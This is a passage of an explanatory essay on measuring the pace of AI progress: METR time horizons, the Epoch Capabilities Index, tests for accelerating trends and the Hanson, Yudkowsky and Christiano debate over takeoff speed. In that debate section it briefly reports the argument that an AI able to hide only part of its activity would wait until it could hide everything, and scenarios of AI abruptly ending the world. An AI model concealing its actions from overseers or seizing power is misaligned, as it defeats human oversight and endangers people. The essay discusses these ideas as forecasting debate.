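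Nguyen and Fithian's estimates predicted results on left-out task families better than the straight-line version did on all twelve of their measures, though for most individual models the improvement was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. They don't dispute the exponential growth. Their larger worry is about tasks longer than METR's current ones, because nobody knows whether difficulty will keep rising with length at the same rate. If METR adds week-long tasks and difficulty stays flat over another range of lengths among them, the horizon could jump without any unusual gain in ability.

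### Horizons in other kinds of work

METR's main set consists of software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to nine existing benchmarks, mostly using published scores. Where only an overall score was available, it assumed the average slope from METR's own tasks and estimated the horizon that would produce that score.

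| Kind of task | Horizon in early to mid-2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| METR's software and research tasks | About 100 minutes | About 4 months |
| Science questions, maths contests, competitive programming | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer through its screen or browser | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Tesla's self-driving software | – | About 20 months |

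No kind of task showed growth clearly slower than exponential, but the length of task AI can do differs enormously between kinds. If the tasks it can do are 50 times shorter in computer use than in software, and their length doubles every four months, computer use will take nearly two years to reach the current software level. In the same month, it could have been accurate to say that AI can do hour-long tasks or only two-minute tasks, depending on the kind of task.

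The gap in computer use also shows how a jump might happen. In OSWorld, one of the two benchmarks behind that row, more than 75 percent of the failures its developers examined involved inaccurate mouse clicks. The models often had a good plan but couldn't carry it out. More accurate clicking would let them use the planning ability they already had, so their scores would rise suddenly, much as the Atlantic speed record did when aircraft gained enough range to make the crossing.

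In some areas the horizon is nearly meaningless. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7 percent of questions correctly on videos under two minutes and 67.4 percent on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If that trend continued, its accuracy would fall to 50 percent only on videos longer than 1,000 minutes, although nobody tested it on videos nearly that long. A longer video doesn't necessarily take more steps to understand, because the question often concerns only a few moments. METR therefore left out benchmarks on which doubling the length barely changed most models' odds of success. Measuring tasks by price has a similar problem. On a set of freelance programming jobs, the success of OpenAI's o1 did not correlate significantly with what the jobs paid.

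The agreement between growth rates is weaker evidence than it looks, since many of the human times were rough estimates. For competitive programming, METR used one researcher's recollection of how long easy, medium and hard problems took during interview preparation. A critic writing at Transformer argues that these benchmarks share too many faults with METR's graph to confirm it, including guessed times, unrealistic tasks and companies that train specifically for them. METR partly agrees, as it expects benchmarks to be easier than real work and thinks their creators may choose areas where progress is about to happen. The comparison is good evidence that METR's software tasks are not an outlier among benchmarks, but much weaker evidence about nursing or management, two common and well-paid occupations whose main skills hardly appear in any of the benchmarks.

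### Office tasks and a much flatter curve

Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, looked at a much broader range of work. They took more than 6,000 tasks from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations, had 41 language models attempt examples of them, and collected over 60,000 ratings from people with experience in the job. An answer counted as a success if a manager would accept it without edits.

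Success on the office tasks barely depended on length. When a task becomes ten times longer, the log-odds of success fall by 0.27, or about 6.6 percentage points at the average success rate of 60 percent. On METR's tasks, by their calculation, the log-odds fall by 1.08.

When success rates fall steeply as tasks get longer, Mertens and colleagues call the pattern of progress a "crashing wave". Models go from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding at tasks of a certain length, while their success rates on other tasks hardly change. When the decline is gradual, progress is a "rising tide", in which success rates rise by a similar amount at every task length. The best models succeeded on about 60 percent of 90-minute tasks in the second quarter of 2024 and just over 70 percent in the third quarter of 2025, with similar gains on shorter and longer tasks.

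The horizon makes this gentle rise look extremely fast. If log-odds rise by $\delta$ a year and fall by $b$ for each tenfold increase in length, the time needed for the horizon to double is

$$T_2 = \frac{b\,\log_{10} 2}{\delta}$$

Mertens and colleagues find a doubling time of 2.7 months, which with $b = 0.27$ implies that $\delta$ is about 0.36 per year. With the same $\delta$, a curve as steep as METR's would give a doubling time of nearly 11 months. METR's tasks have a doubling time of 131 days, which implies a $\delta$ of about 0.9. AI is therefore improving faster at office work than at METR's software tasks when measured by doubling time, but less than half as fast when measured by the odds of success.

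The same thing happens within the office tasks. When Mertens and colleagues counted only answers better than an average worker's, the doubling time fell to 1.6 months, but the failure rate took longer to halve, at 3.2 to 4.5 years compared with 2.2 to 2.8 years under the ordinary standard. They prefer to measure progress by the change in success rates, which is surely right for curves this flat.

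The reason the two curves differ so much is still unclear. Leaving the shortest tasks out of METR's data only reduces the slope from 1.08 to 0.99. Errors in the reported task times would flatten the curve, but the researchers estimate that a typical error would have to be more than fivefold to explain the gap. They suspect the nature of the tasks matters more, since METR's tasks mostly have one correct result and their own tasks often don't.

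The field of work can't be the whole explanation, because the slope for computing and mathematical occupations was 0.29, about the same as for the full set. The format may matter more. Each office task included all the necessary information and required a written answer of at most 700 words, whereas an agent in METR's tests has to keep a program working through many steps. Reducing a two-day task to a prompt and a page of text may remove much of what makes it long. If so, the rising tide may describe progress on written answers better than progress on whole jobs.

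### Why growth rates are sturdier than levels

METR's human times are noisy. METR estimates that 80 percent of individual attempts are within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80 percent of the expert guesses are within a factor of four. Much of this error has little effect on the growth rate. If every human time were twice its true value, every horizon would be doubled too, which would raise the whole line on a logarithmic scale without changing its slope.

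In a November 2026 reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler carried the uncertainty in how long tasks take people through to the final results, and also tried counting people's failed attempts, which METR ignores. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, but the time horizons were much less stable. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting failed attempts raised them by 28 to 47 percent.

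Errors in estimated task length can distort the trend more if they grow with task length. METR (2026), in a note by Thomas Kwa on the limits of time horizons, argues that even these errors should hardly affect the long-run trend because the tasks cover a roughly 10,000-fold range of lengths, or about 13 doublings. If METR's longest tasks take half as long as it estimates, the range contains about 12 doublings instead of 13, and the true doubling time is about 8 percent longer.

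But the argument is weaker for recent trends. There are only 3.6 doublings between a one-hour and a twelve-hour horizon, so the same mistake would make the true doubling time 39 percent longer. METR has measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. It suspects that its time estimates for most of the longest tasks are too high, because the highest values in any noisy list tend to be there partly by error. There could also be a bias in the other direction if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, whose quick times would make long tasks look too short and hide some of the growth. ErnestScribbler could not test this and asked METR for the data.

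The choice of success level can matter far more than any of these errors. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* uses METR's data to find the longest tasks on which a model is still more reliable than the people METR timed. This horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50 percent horizon over the same period. Both people and models fail more often on longer tasks, so their success curves slope in the same direction, and a small improvement in the model moves the crossing point a long way. If models became more reliable than people at every length, the curves would never cross and the horizon would be infinite, even though the models would still fail some tasks.

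## Combining benchmarks into an index and testing it for a change of pace

A capability index can draw on many more benchmarks than METR's time horizon because it doesn't need tasks with known human completion times. However, Nguyen and Fithian note that the index's units are harder to interpret than minutes. An index is also well suited to testing for a change of pace, because it gives one long series instead of many short ones.

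### How the Epoch Capabilities Index compares models

Most benchmarks stop being useful within a few years. Early models score close to zero on them and later ones close to the maximum, so no single benchmark can compare GPT-4 with the models of 2026. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, get around this by estimating the capability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark together. The method resembles item response theory, but it uses overall benchmark scores instead of answers to individual questions. The expected score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

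$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

where $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha_b$ is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 percent. The slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4:

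| Model's capability | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

The same ten-point gain in capability raises the score by 20 percentage points on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and by 47 on ARC-AGI. Someone who followed only ARC-AGI would see a much more sudden advance than someone who followed only WeirdML.

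The method can compare models that never took the same test, as long as other models' scores link the tests they took. Suppose an easy benchmark and a hard one both have a slope of 0.1. At this slope, a model scores 73 percent on a benchmark whose difficulty is 10 points below its capability and 27 percent on one whose difficulty is 10 points above it.

| Model | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
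|---|---|---|
| Old | 50% | – |
| Middle | 73% | 27% |
| New | – | 73% |

The middle model is 10 points above the old one, the hard benchmark is 10 points above the middle model, and the new model is 10 points above the hard benchmark. The new model is therefore 30 points ahead of the old one. The formula also estimates the missing scores. The old model would score about 12 percent on the hard benchmark, and the new one about 95 percent on the easy one.

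This result depends on the middle model. If its developer had trained it specially for the hard benchmark and it had scored 50 percent, that benchmark would look 10 points easier, and the new model's lead would shrink to 20 points even though the new model had not changed. Real data have many models linking the benchmarks, which reduces this risk. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs.

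Epoch AI has to fix two points on the scale because the predicted scores would stay the same if it added the same number to every capability and difficulty, or if it stretched the scale and reduced the slopes to match. It sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The calculation doesn't use release dates or computing power, so the straight line in the index since 2024 isn't built into the method.

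### What a single number leaves out

According to the formula, a more capable model should do better on every benchmark, but people and AI models don't fit on one such scale. Most people get nearly everything right on ARC-AGI but do little better than chance on difficult science questions, and many models do the opposite. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* therefore gives each model and each group of people four scores instead of one.

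The index's prediction errors also reflect Claude models' strength in coding and weakness in vision. Ho and colleagues found that these models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. The predictions were still fairly good overall, with an average $R^2$ of 0.71 on benchmarks with more than 25 scores.

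The choice of benchmarks implicitly weights an index like this. If Epoch AI split a benchmark into two similar halves and entered them separately, its influence would roughly double. Ho and colleagues think their collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning, so a burst of progress there would move the index more than equal progress in skills that few benchmarks test. The size of a point also depends on modelling assumptions such as the S-shaped curve, which is why Lewis compares the index to IQ.

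### An index with fixed weights

The alternative is to choose the categories and their weights openly. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) divides the mental abilities of a well-educated adult into ten domains, based on a long-established theory of human intelligence. Each domain is worth 10 points, and a total of 100 would mean artificial general intelligence.

| Domain | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Gain |
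|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | 4 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 27 | 57 | 30 |

A third of the gain comes from vision and hearing. GPT-4 scored zero on both because, in this assessment, it could not process images or sound, so these 10 points partly reflect gaining the ability to process them at all. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) uses the same domains but leaves these two out. The next table shows the effect of dropping them and weighting the other eight equally. It also shows a weighting of all ten domains that might suit someone interested in scientific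 work, with a quarter for mathematics, a quarter for on-the-spot reasoning, and the rest split equally among the other eight.

| Weighting | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten equal domains | 27.0 | 57.0 | 30.0 |
| Without vision and hearing | 33.8 | 58.8 | 25.0 |
| Half on mathematics and reasoning | 24.4 | 67.5 | 43.1 |

The gain is 72 percent larger in the last row than in the middle row, even though both use the same two models and test results. Hendrycks and colleagues say that equal weights are one of many reasonable choices.

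How the scores are combined matters too. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) notes that the total is an arithmetic mean, which lets strength in one domain make up for weakness in another. A geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together, would give both models zero because neither can store long-term memories, so the index would show no progress between them. That seems too harsh, but Hendrycks and colleagues also warn that a model with 90 points and no long-term memory would still have a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing the scores for every domain.

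Anyone can see fixed weights and try others, but an index that uses them has a ceiling. GPT-5 already has full marks in mathematics, so no later model can score higher there, even if it is much better. Epoch AI's index can keep rising as long as somebody supplies harder benchmarks, which makes it more useful for studying the pace of progress.

### Fitting a straight line and a bent one

A simple test for a change of pace fits two curves to the same series. One is a straight line, and the other is a line with a bend at date $\tau$:

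$$y = a + bt \qquad\qquad y = a + bt + c\,\max(0,\; t-\tau)$$

The bent line has slope $b$ before the bend and $b + c$ after it. It always fits past data at least as well as the straight line, because setting $c$ to zero makes it straight. It is fairer to compare how well the two lines predict the scores of models released later.

The scores that Epoch AI published in September 2026 are enough for a small version of this test. Fourteen models set records between March 2023 and the end of 2025. A straight line fitted to them rises by 12.8 points a year. The best bent line is flat until about February 2024 and then rises by 16 points a year. Four more models set records in the first half of 2026:

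| Model | Actual score | Straight line | Bent line |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex (February) | 156.2 | 155.2 | 157.8 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro (March) | 158.6 | 156.2 | 159.0 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro (April) | 161.7 | 157.9 | 161.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 (June) | 162.5 | 159.5 | 163.2 |

The apparent acceleration depends entirely on GPT-4. The bent line misses by 0.8 points on average and the straight one by 2.6, but the flat part of the bent line is there only because of that model. Without it, a straight line through the other 13 models makes exactly the same predictions as the bent line, and the acceleration disappears. The Decoder calls GPT-4 "a genuine outlier at launch", and a model that far ahead of other models makes progress over the following year look slow.

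### Did progress speed up in 2024?

Older models can help show whether progress before 2024 was slow. For its earlier analysis, Epoch AI extended the index back to December 2021, so that it included 17 record-setting models. Epoch AI tried 5,000 dates for the change of pace and found the best fit at 8 April 2024, with progress of 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 after.

Epoch AI compared the two lines on the data it had used to fit them, so it had to charge the bent line for its extra flexibility. One standard way is the Akaike information criterion (AIC). For fits of this kind, leaving out a constant, it is

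$$\text{AIC} = n \ln\left(\frac{\text{RSS}}{n}\right) + 2k$$

where $n$ is the number of models, RSS is the sum of the squared errors and $k$ is the number of parameters. Lower is better. The straight line scored 48.8 and the bent one 43.6, which implies that the bend reduced the squared errors by about 40 percent. A stricter criterion, the BIC, also favoured the bend, by 47.0 to 50.4. When Epoch AI repeated the comparison on 2,000 random resamples of the data, the bent line won 90 percent of the time on AIC and about 80 percent on BIC.

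The resamples also show how uncertain the details are:

| Quantity | Best estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Points a year before the bend | 8.3 | 6 to 11 |
| Points a year after the bend | 15.5 | 13 to 18 |
| Speed-up | 1.85 times | 1.3 to 3.1 times |
| Date of the bend | April 2024 | March 2023 to August 2024 |

Much of the uncertainty comes from the choice of starting point. Between Google's GLaM in December 2021 and Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, the record rose by about 8 points a year. Starting from GPT-3.5 in March 2022 gives about 4 points a year, and starting from GPT-4 gives less than 1. All three rates are slower than progress since February 2024, which is some evidence that the acceleration is real. But from GLaM to GPT-4, the record rose by about 13 points a year, so the same data could show fast progress interrupted by one slow year. The scores from before 2023 are too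 uncertain to settle this. For example, GLaM's score is 109, with an interval from 89 to 116.

The bend's date of April 2024 is also puzzling, because the first reasoning models came out five months later. Epoch AI required the two halves of the bent line to meet, which may partly explain the early date. If progress jumped and sped up at the same time, a line that cannot jump has to bend earlier to reach the higher level. Epoch AI's separate trend lines for reasoning and other models are nearly 5 points apart in September 2024 and, extended backwards, cross in early February. If reasoning models caused the whole change, the bend should therefore fall roughly between February and September.

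Reasoning models may not have caused all of the faster progress. The trend of 6 points a year for other models averages two very different years. The best score among them rose only 0.3 points between March 2023 and February 2024, then 11 points in the next twelve months, ending with GPT-4.5. Epoch AI also sorted the models by hand, and counts every model after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model. Grouping models this way is similar to grouping tasks into categories, and the contrast between 6 and 14 points a year partly depends on it.

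### How often the test raises a false alarm

Ho and colleagues checked their version of the test on artificial data. The test flags an acceleration when the slope after the best-fitting bend is more than a set multiple of the slope before it. With a moderate amount of noise, it detected a doubling of the pace within two or three months. But when the pace hadn't changed, it still flagged an acceleration 38 percent of the time on average, with rates from 14 to 54 percent depending on the noise and the length of the series.

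Suppose that one period in five contains a real doubling and that the test always catches it. Over 100 periods, the test would raise 20 true alarms and about 30 false ones, so only about 40 percent of the alarms would be right. Ho and colleagues recommend treating an alarm as a reason to look further.

Their result for the real data also shows how arbitrary a cut-off can be. They found a bend in April 2024, with a speed-up of 1.95 times. Their cut-off was 2, so by their rule this was not an acceleration, though it would be odd to draw a different conclusion from 1.95 than from 2.05.

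### Comparing several curves on later models

Progress could also speed up gradually, with no bend, and Epoch AI acknowledges that its early test may have assumed too abrupt a change. Its *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) therefore compares eight curves, including a straight line, a bent line, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, an exponential and a hyperbola.

The report fits each curve to the models released up to some date and measures how far its predictions for the next six months are from the results. It then adds one more observation and repeats the process. A curve that follows the noise in past data will usually do badly on this test. The report also drops observations to see whether a different curve then performs best.

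Epoch AI found that progress had clearly sped up, compared with a single straight line, on three of the four metrics it examined: its own index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and an index of mathematics benchmarks. Across the three, fitting separate lines to reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions. The line for reasoning models began with a jump in level and rose two to three times as fast as the other. But several other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well on each metric, so Epoch AI concluded that it could not give a precise growth rate.

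The three metrics aren't fully independent evidence. The mathematics index uses FrontierMath, MATH Level 5 and a set of mock competition problems, all of which were also in the data that Ho and colleagues used. All three metrics also concentrate on programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and companies have trained their models hardest.

A single straight line predicted best on the fourth metric, which is based on WeirdML. Models get five attempts at each WeirdML problem and no outside tools. Recent training has not focused on these conditions, which might explain why progress didn't speed up there. But WeirdML has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a change.

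### Do time horizons now grow tenfold a year?

*METR Time Horizons* estimates that METR's horizons grow about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. Tenfold growth means doubling every 110 days, a rate between METR's estimates for models since 2023 and since 2024. A forecast depends heavily on the rate chosen. The table takes Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 320 minutes in November 2025 and projects it two years ahead at different rates.

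| Trend | Doubling time | Growth per year | Horizon in November 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold | 70 hours |
| Models since 2023 | 131 days | 7-fold | 250 hours |
| Tenfold claim | 110 days | 10-fold | 530 hours |
| Models since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | 1,600 hours |

The forecasts range from less than two working weeks to about nine working months. They also all assume a constant growth rate, but the post predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once companies can no longer rapidly increase the share of computing power they use for reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts.

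One of the post's commenters saw a different pattern in the horizons at 80 percent reliability, with little progress after GPT-4, a rapid rise up to OpenAI's o3, and then a return to the earlier slope. On this reading, reasoning models caused a large one-time gain but not a lasting increase in pace. Another commenter pointed out that Claude Opus 4.6, whose 50 percent horizon had caused much excitement, was roughly on a straight line at 80 percent.

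Later results slightly favour the faster curves. According to Globaia, METR's horizon reached roughly 17 hours in April 2026. Starting from Opus 4.5, growth of tenfold a year would have given about 13 hours by then, and the long-run trend about 9. But METR considers measurements above 16 hours less reliable, and a single model can easily be ahead of the trend. These data are good evidence that horizons have grown faster since 2024 than before, but they aren't yet enough to distinguish a lasting tenfold rate from a temporary burst or from growth that is still speeding up.

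### Searching many categories for a break

Suppose someone tests 20 independent task categories for a change of pace, with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm in each. If nothing has changed anywhere, the chance of at least one false break is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$$

If a researcher tests 20 task categories in which the pace of progress never changed, on average one will show a break at the 5 percent level by chance. If the researcher publishes only that category, readers will see a result that looks significant and have no way of knowing about the other 19.

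Scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together, so real categories are not independent. This usually makes the chance of at least one false alarm lower than 64 percent, but false alarms also tend to come in groups. If three related categories all show a break, they may seem to confirm one another even though all three breaks come from a single model that scored well by chance.

Trying several starting dates, success thresholds or scoring methods has the same effect as trying several categories, and so does repeating the test after every release. A new record is set about every seven weeks, so an analyst who checks each time will run the test about seven times a year. Ho and colleagues suggest using statistical methods that allow for repeated checks.

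A stricter threshold for each category reduces false alarms. With 20 categories, requiring a false alarm rate of 0.25 percent in each keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5 percent, but a real change then takes longer to detect. When a search has turned up an interesting break, it's better to retest that category alone on models released afterwards. A false break would pass a second test at the 5 percent level only one time in twenty.

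The best protection is to choose the categories, metric and prediction before the results come in, and then report every category examined. Epoch AI did part of this in its comparison of eight curves. It chose six months as its main forecasting period in advance, and reported WeirdML alongside the three metrics on which progress had sped up.

Anyone can also test its September 2026 trend line against future scores. If a model sets a new record on 1 January 2027, the line predicts a score of 170, with a 90 percent interval from 166 to 176. A score of 174 would therefore be consistent with the old pace, but 180 would be evidence against it.

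The check is fair only if the index stays the same. Mantell and Stewart reported in July 2026 that Epoch AI had just added seven benchmarks to the index. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November report on a new statistical method for calculating the scores. Companies also have their own versions, and METR used Anthropic's in its November 2026 assessment of that company. A forecast should name the version of the index, the list of benchmarks and the date of the data, so that nobody mistakes a change in the index for a change in AI progress.

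## The debate over sudden takeoff and where each side drew its categories

The pace of AI progress matters most for takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A takeoff lasting years would give people time to study systems slightly below human level, learn from their failures and get governments involved. If it lasts only days, any safety measures have to be ready beforehand.

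In 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky debated how long an AI takeoff would last. As *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts, Hanson expected a change like the Industrial Revolution, in which many inventions build on one another over decades and no single moment stands out. Yudkowsky thought AI could go from human-like to vastly superhuman in a few hours to a few years. Hanson also expected the first such AIs to be copies of human brains running on computers, which looks less likely now that machine learning has advanced much faster than brain copying.

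Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made a new case for gradual change in his 2018 essay "Takeoff Speeds". Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated the question in a long online chat that September. They agreed that AI would eventually transform the world very quickly, but disagreed about how much it would do before then.

### Steady improvement or a critical point

Christiano argues that before anyone builds an incredibly capable AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one. The worse one would still be very valuable, so companies would build and use it. If a project can raise money for an AI that could take over the world, someone could probably have raised half as much six months earlier for one that transforms the economy, and made enormous profits in the meantime.

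Christiano applies the same reasoning to AI that improves AI, and expects mediocre systems to come before great ones. At some point, he argues, AI will make the whole field of AI research twice as fast. The next doubling might take six months and the one after that three, so even a gradual takeoff ends in extremely fast change. He still gives a fast takeoff a probability of about one third.

Yudkowsky accepts that every powerful system will have precursors but doubts that the precursors will have nearly as much effect as the system itself. Chimpanzees have most of the biological machinery of the human brain, yet far less than a tenth of humanity's influence on the world. No cryptocurrency came out a year before Bitcoin with 95 percent of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. An AI that can hide only 95 percent of what it is doing has a reason not to act until it can hide everything.

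Yudkowsky also compares self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction, in which each neutron leads to $k$ new ones on average. Starting with 1,000 neutrons, the expected number after 10,000 generations is about 0.05 if $k$ is 0.999 and about 22 million if $k$ is 1.001:

$$1000 \times 0.999^{10000} \approx 0.05 \qquad\qquad 1000 \times 1.001^{10000} \approx 22{,}000{,}000$$

This is a threshold effect, and smooth progress in the design of the reactor would not prevent it.

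*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* questions the comparison between self-improving AI and a nuclear chain reaction. A chain reaction can die out because it loses neutrons, but an AI that keeps its improvements has no obvious equivalent loss. Any AI that can reliably improve itself is therefore already past the critical point, however slowly it works. The important question is then whether each improvement takes more or less time than the last. Discoveries get harder as researchers use up the easy ones, but a smarter researcher finds them faster. This way of putting the question seems better because people can start measuring both effects while AI is still fairly weak.

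The chimpanzee example is a problem for Christiano's view, but he answers that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for their ability to do science or build machines. He argues that optimization tends to improve its target metric steadily, while other metrics can change very fast. AI companies will be trying to make their systems useful, so he expects usefulness to rise smoothly. Grace made a similar guess about older technologies, whose jumps were concentrated in product features.

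Yudkowsky replies that the example still shows that a fairly small change in design can bring many abilities at once, and that companies might come across such a change too. Both points seem right. The example shows that such a jump is possible, but it is weak evidence about how likely one is in AI.

### A test based on world output

Christiano proposed a test to separate the two views. Takeoff is slow if world output completes a four-year doubling before its first one-year doubling begins. Output now grows about 3 percent a year, doubling about every 25 years. Doubling in four years would require growth of 19 percent a year.

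A takeoff that passes this test could still feel very sudden. *a slow takeoff might still look fast* supposes that AI output triples every year and that AI can fully replace human workers, so total output is the sum of AI and human output. If human output stays at 100, the economy grows as follows.

| Year | AI output at the start | Total output | Growth during the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 101.2 | 2% |
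| 2 | 3.7 | 103.7 | 7% |
| 3 | 11.1 | 111.1 | 20% |
| 4 | 33.3 | 133.3 | 50% |
| 5 | 100 | 200 | 100% |

Over the first four years, output grows by a factor of 1.98, and a little ordinary growth in human output would push that past 2. This takeoff is slow by Christiano's test, although someone living in year 2 would have seen nothing very strange in the economic figures. If AI output quadrupled every year instead, the first one-year doubling would begin when total output was only 150, and the takeoff would cross the test's threshold and count as fast.

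World output is a good test of whether people will have years of warning from the economy, but a poor one of whether AI abilities jump. Yudkowsky expects output to stay on trend until AI abruptly ends the world, partly because regulators can delay technologies like self-driving cars for years after they work. Output is also the sum of an enormous number of small things, many of which depend on one another, so a breakthrough in one hardly changes the total. If Yudkowsky is right, AI abilities could improve steadily for decades and the test would still show a fast takeoff.

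AI Impacts searched history for growth that would fail the test, meaning that output doubled without first having doubled over a period four times as long. It found only two cases, both between 10,000 BC and 4,000 BC. Christiano had thought there were none. The figures for that period are mostly population estimates, so they are weak evidence.

### Which trend AlphaGo broke

Yudkowsky's favourite example from AI was AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the top-ranked human player of the board game Go in 2017. He thought that it contained few new ideas but broke the trend in playing strength, and that people who expected smooth progress should have been surprised.

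Christiano thought Yudkowsky was exaggerating the jump. In a second conversation, Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky went through the numbers. Players' strength is measured in Elo points, and a player with a 200-point lead wins about three games in four. Go programs had been gaining roughly 200 points a year. The first version of AlphaGo was four or five "stones" stronger than the best programs of four years earlier, with a stone worth about 230 points, so it was perhaps a year ahead of the trend. But AlphaGo Zero, a later version from 2017, was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012. By the measure that AI Impacts uses,

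$$D = \frac{3200}{200} - 5 = 11 \text{ years}$$

Some of that came from using more computing power during play, and a program's games against versions of itself tend to exaggerate its gains. Christiano first estimated the lead at five or six years and later at about ten. Yudkowsky suspected that someone had chosen stones as the measure in hindsight to make the result look predictable, but Christiano's graph dated from 2014, before AlphaGo. This part of the dispute was factual, and looking at the data brought the two closer together, since a person can believe in gradual progress and still accept that one program was ten years early.

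The conclusion changes if the category is board games in general, because the chess ratings in AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* show no such jump. Those ratings come from games on standard hardware, so a company couldn't raise its program's rating just by using more computers. Yudkowsky guessed, without a strong view, that the chess curve would also bend upwards for DeepMind's programs. DeepMind was mainly trying to play several games with one simple program, and nobody had been tracking progress on that.

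Christiano preferred to compare playing strength with the effort that went into it. Zen, one of the leading earlier Go programs, was mostly the work of a single programmer, while DeepMind had a large team and far more hardware. Extra hardware alone took AlphaGo from about 2,200 Elo points to more than 3,000, a gain that would have taken four years at the old rate. Christiano guessed that strength plotted against research spending would look fairly smooth, but admitted not knowing the details, and neither debater produced the graph. Even if the guess is right, someone forecasting by date would still have needed to know that a rich company was about to start spending heavily on Go.

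Christiano's prediction that AI would move slowly through the human range on many tasks was similarly ambiguous. Grace's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* finds that programs took more than 30 years to get from beginner level to superhuman play, but only about five to get there from strong amateur level. Whether this was slow depends on whether the human range starts with beginners or with strong amateurs.

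One reader of the debate argued that the program's strength may well have risen continuously inside DeepMind from 2014 to 2018, while everyone else saw a few sudden results. With enough freedom to choose the metric, the group and the period, people can nearly always find a straight-line trend afterwards. This is a good objection to explaining AlphaGo in hindsight, but a much weaker one against a trend that someone chose before the result came in, as Christiano did with the 2014 graph.

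### GPT-3 and the score that stayed on trend

Yudkowsky also thought OpenAI's GPT models had appeared surprisingly suddenly. Matthew Barnett, commenting on the debate, pointed to the Penn Treebank, a collection of text that researchers had used for years to test how well language models predict text. GPT-3's score was perhaps one or two years ahead of the earlier trend, which is a fairly small jump.

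The pseudonymous writer Gwern replied that the score had nothing to do with why GPT-3 mattered. The test measures the average bits a model needs per character, so lower is better. Knowing that a model scoring 0.95 is a toy and one scoring 0.90 is largely useless doesn't let anyone predict that one scoring 0.80 will be useful. Gwern wanted to know at what score a model could break into computers or support a business worth billions, and nobody could say.

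If $x(t)$ is the test score at time $t$ and $a = g(x)$ is an ability people care about, then extending the trend forecasts $x$, but forecasting $a$ also requires knowing $g$ for scores that no model has yet reached.

Barnett answered that the claim had always been about predictability. Someone who extended the trend in 2018 would have expected a model with GPT-3's score at about the right time, while many people were predicting that bigger models would stop getting better. A trend that continues is evidence for Christiano's way of forecasting. The score also tracks at least some things that people notice. In tests of a Google chatbot, human ratings of how sensible and specific its answers were rose almost in a straight line as its text prediction improved.

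But predicting a score is different from predicting what a model with that score can do, and nobody seems to have published in 2018 a forecast of GPT-3's abilities. Another commenter noted that such forecasts would have been extremely valuable, so their absence suggests they were very hard to make. Ye and colleagues later found that models' results on individual BIG-bench tasks are often predictable, though their method could learn from other models' results.

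The two sides therefore agreed about the test score and mostly agreed about what GPT-3 could do, but they measured "progress in language models" by different categories, one by text prediction and the other by useful abilities. Their one remaining factual disagreement was whether anyone could have worked out the link between the two in advance, and the evidence as of 2021 favored Gwern's view.

Yudkowsky complained that people were playing a shell game by pointing to a smooth trend in one quantity and then promising smooth progress in another. Christiano thought this was unfair and offered to make predictions about revenue, jobs or any benchmark Yudkowsky chose.

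### Revenue that starts from zero

Revenue has an advantage over a text-prediction score, since people only pay for abilities they want, but whether its growth looks continuous also depends on the choice of category. GPT-3 was arguably the first large language model that anyone could sell, so a graph of revenue from such models stays at zero for years and then suddenly rises. One commenter offered this as a discontinuity that didn't show up in the smooth test scores.

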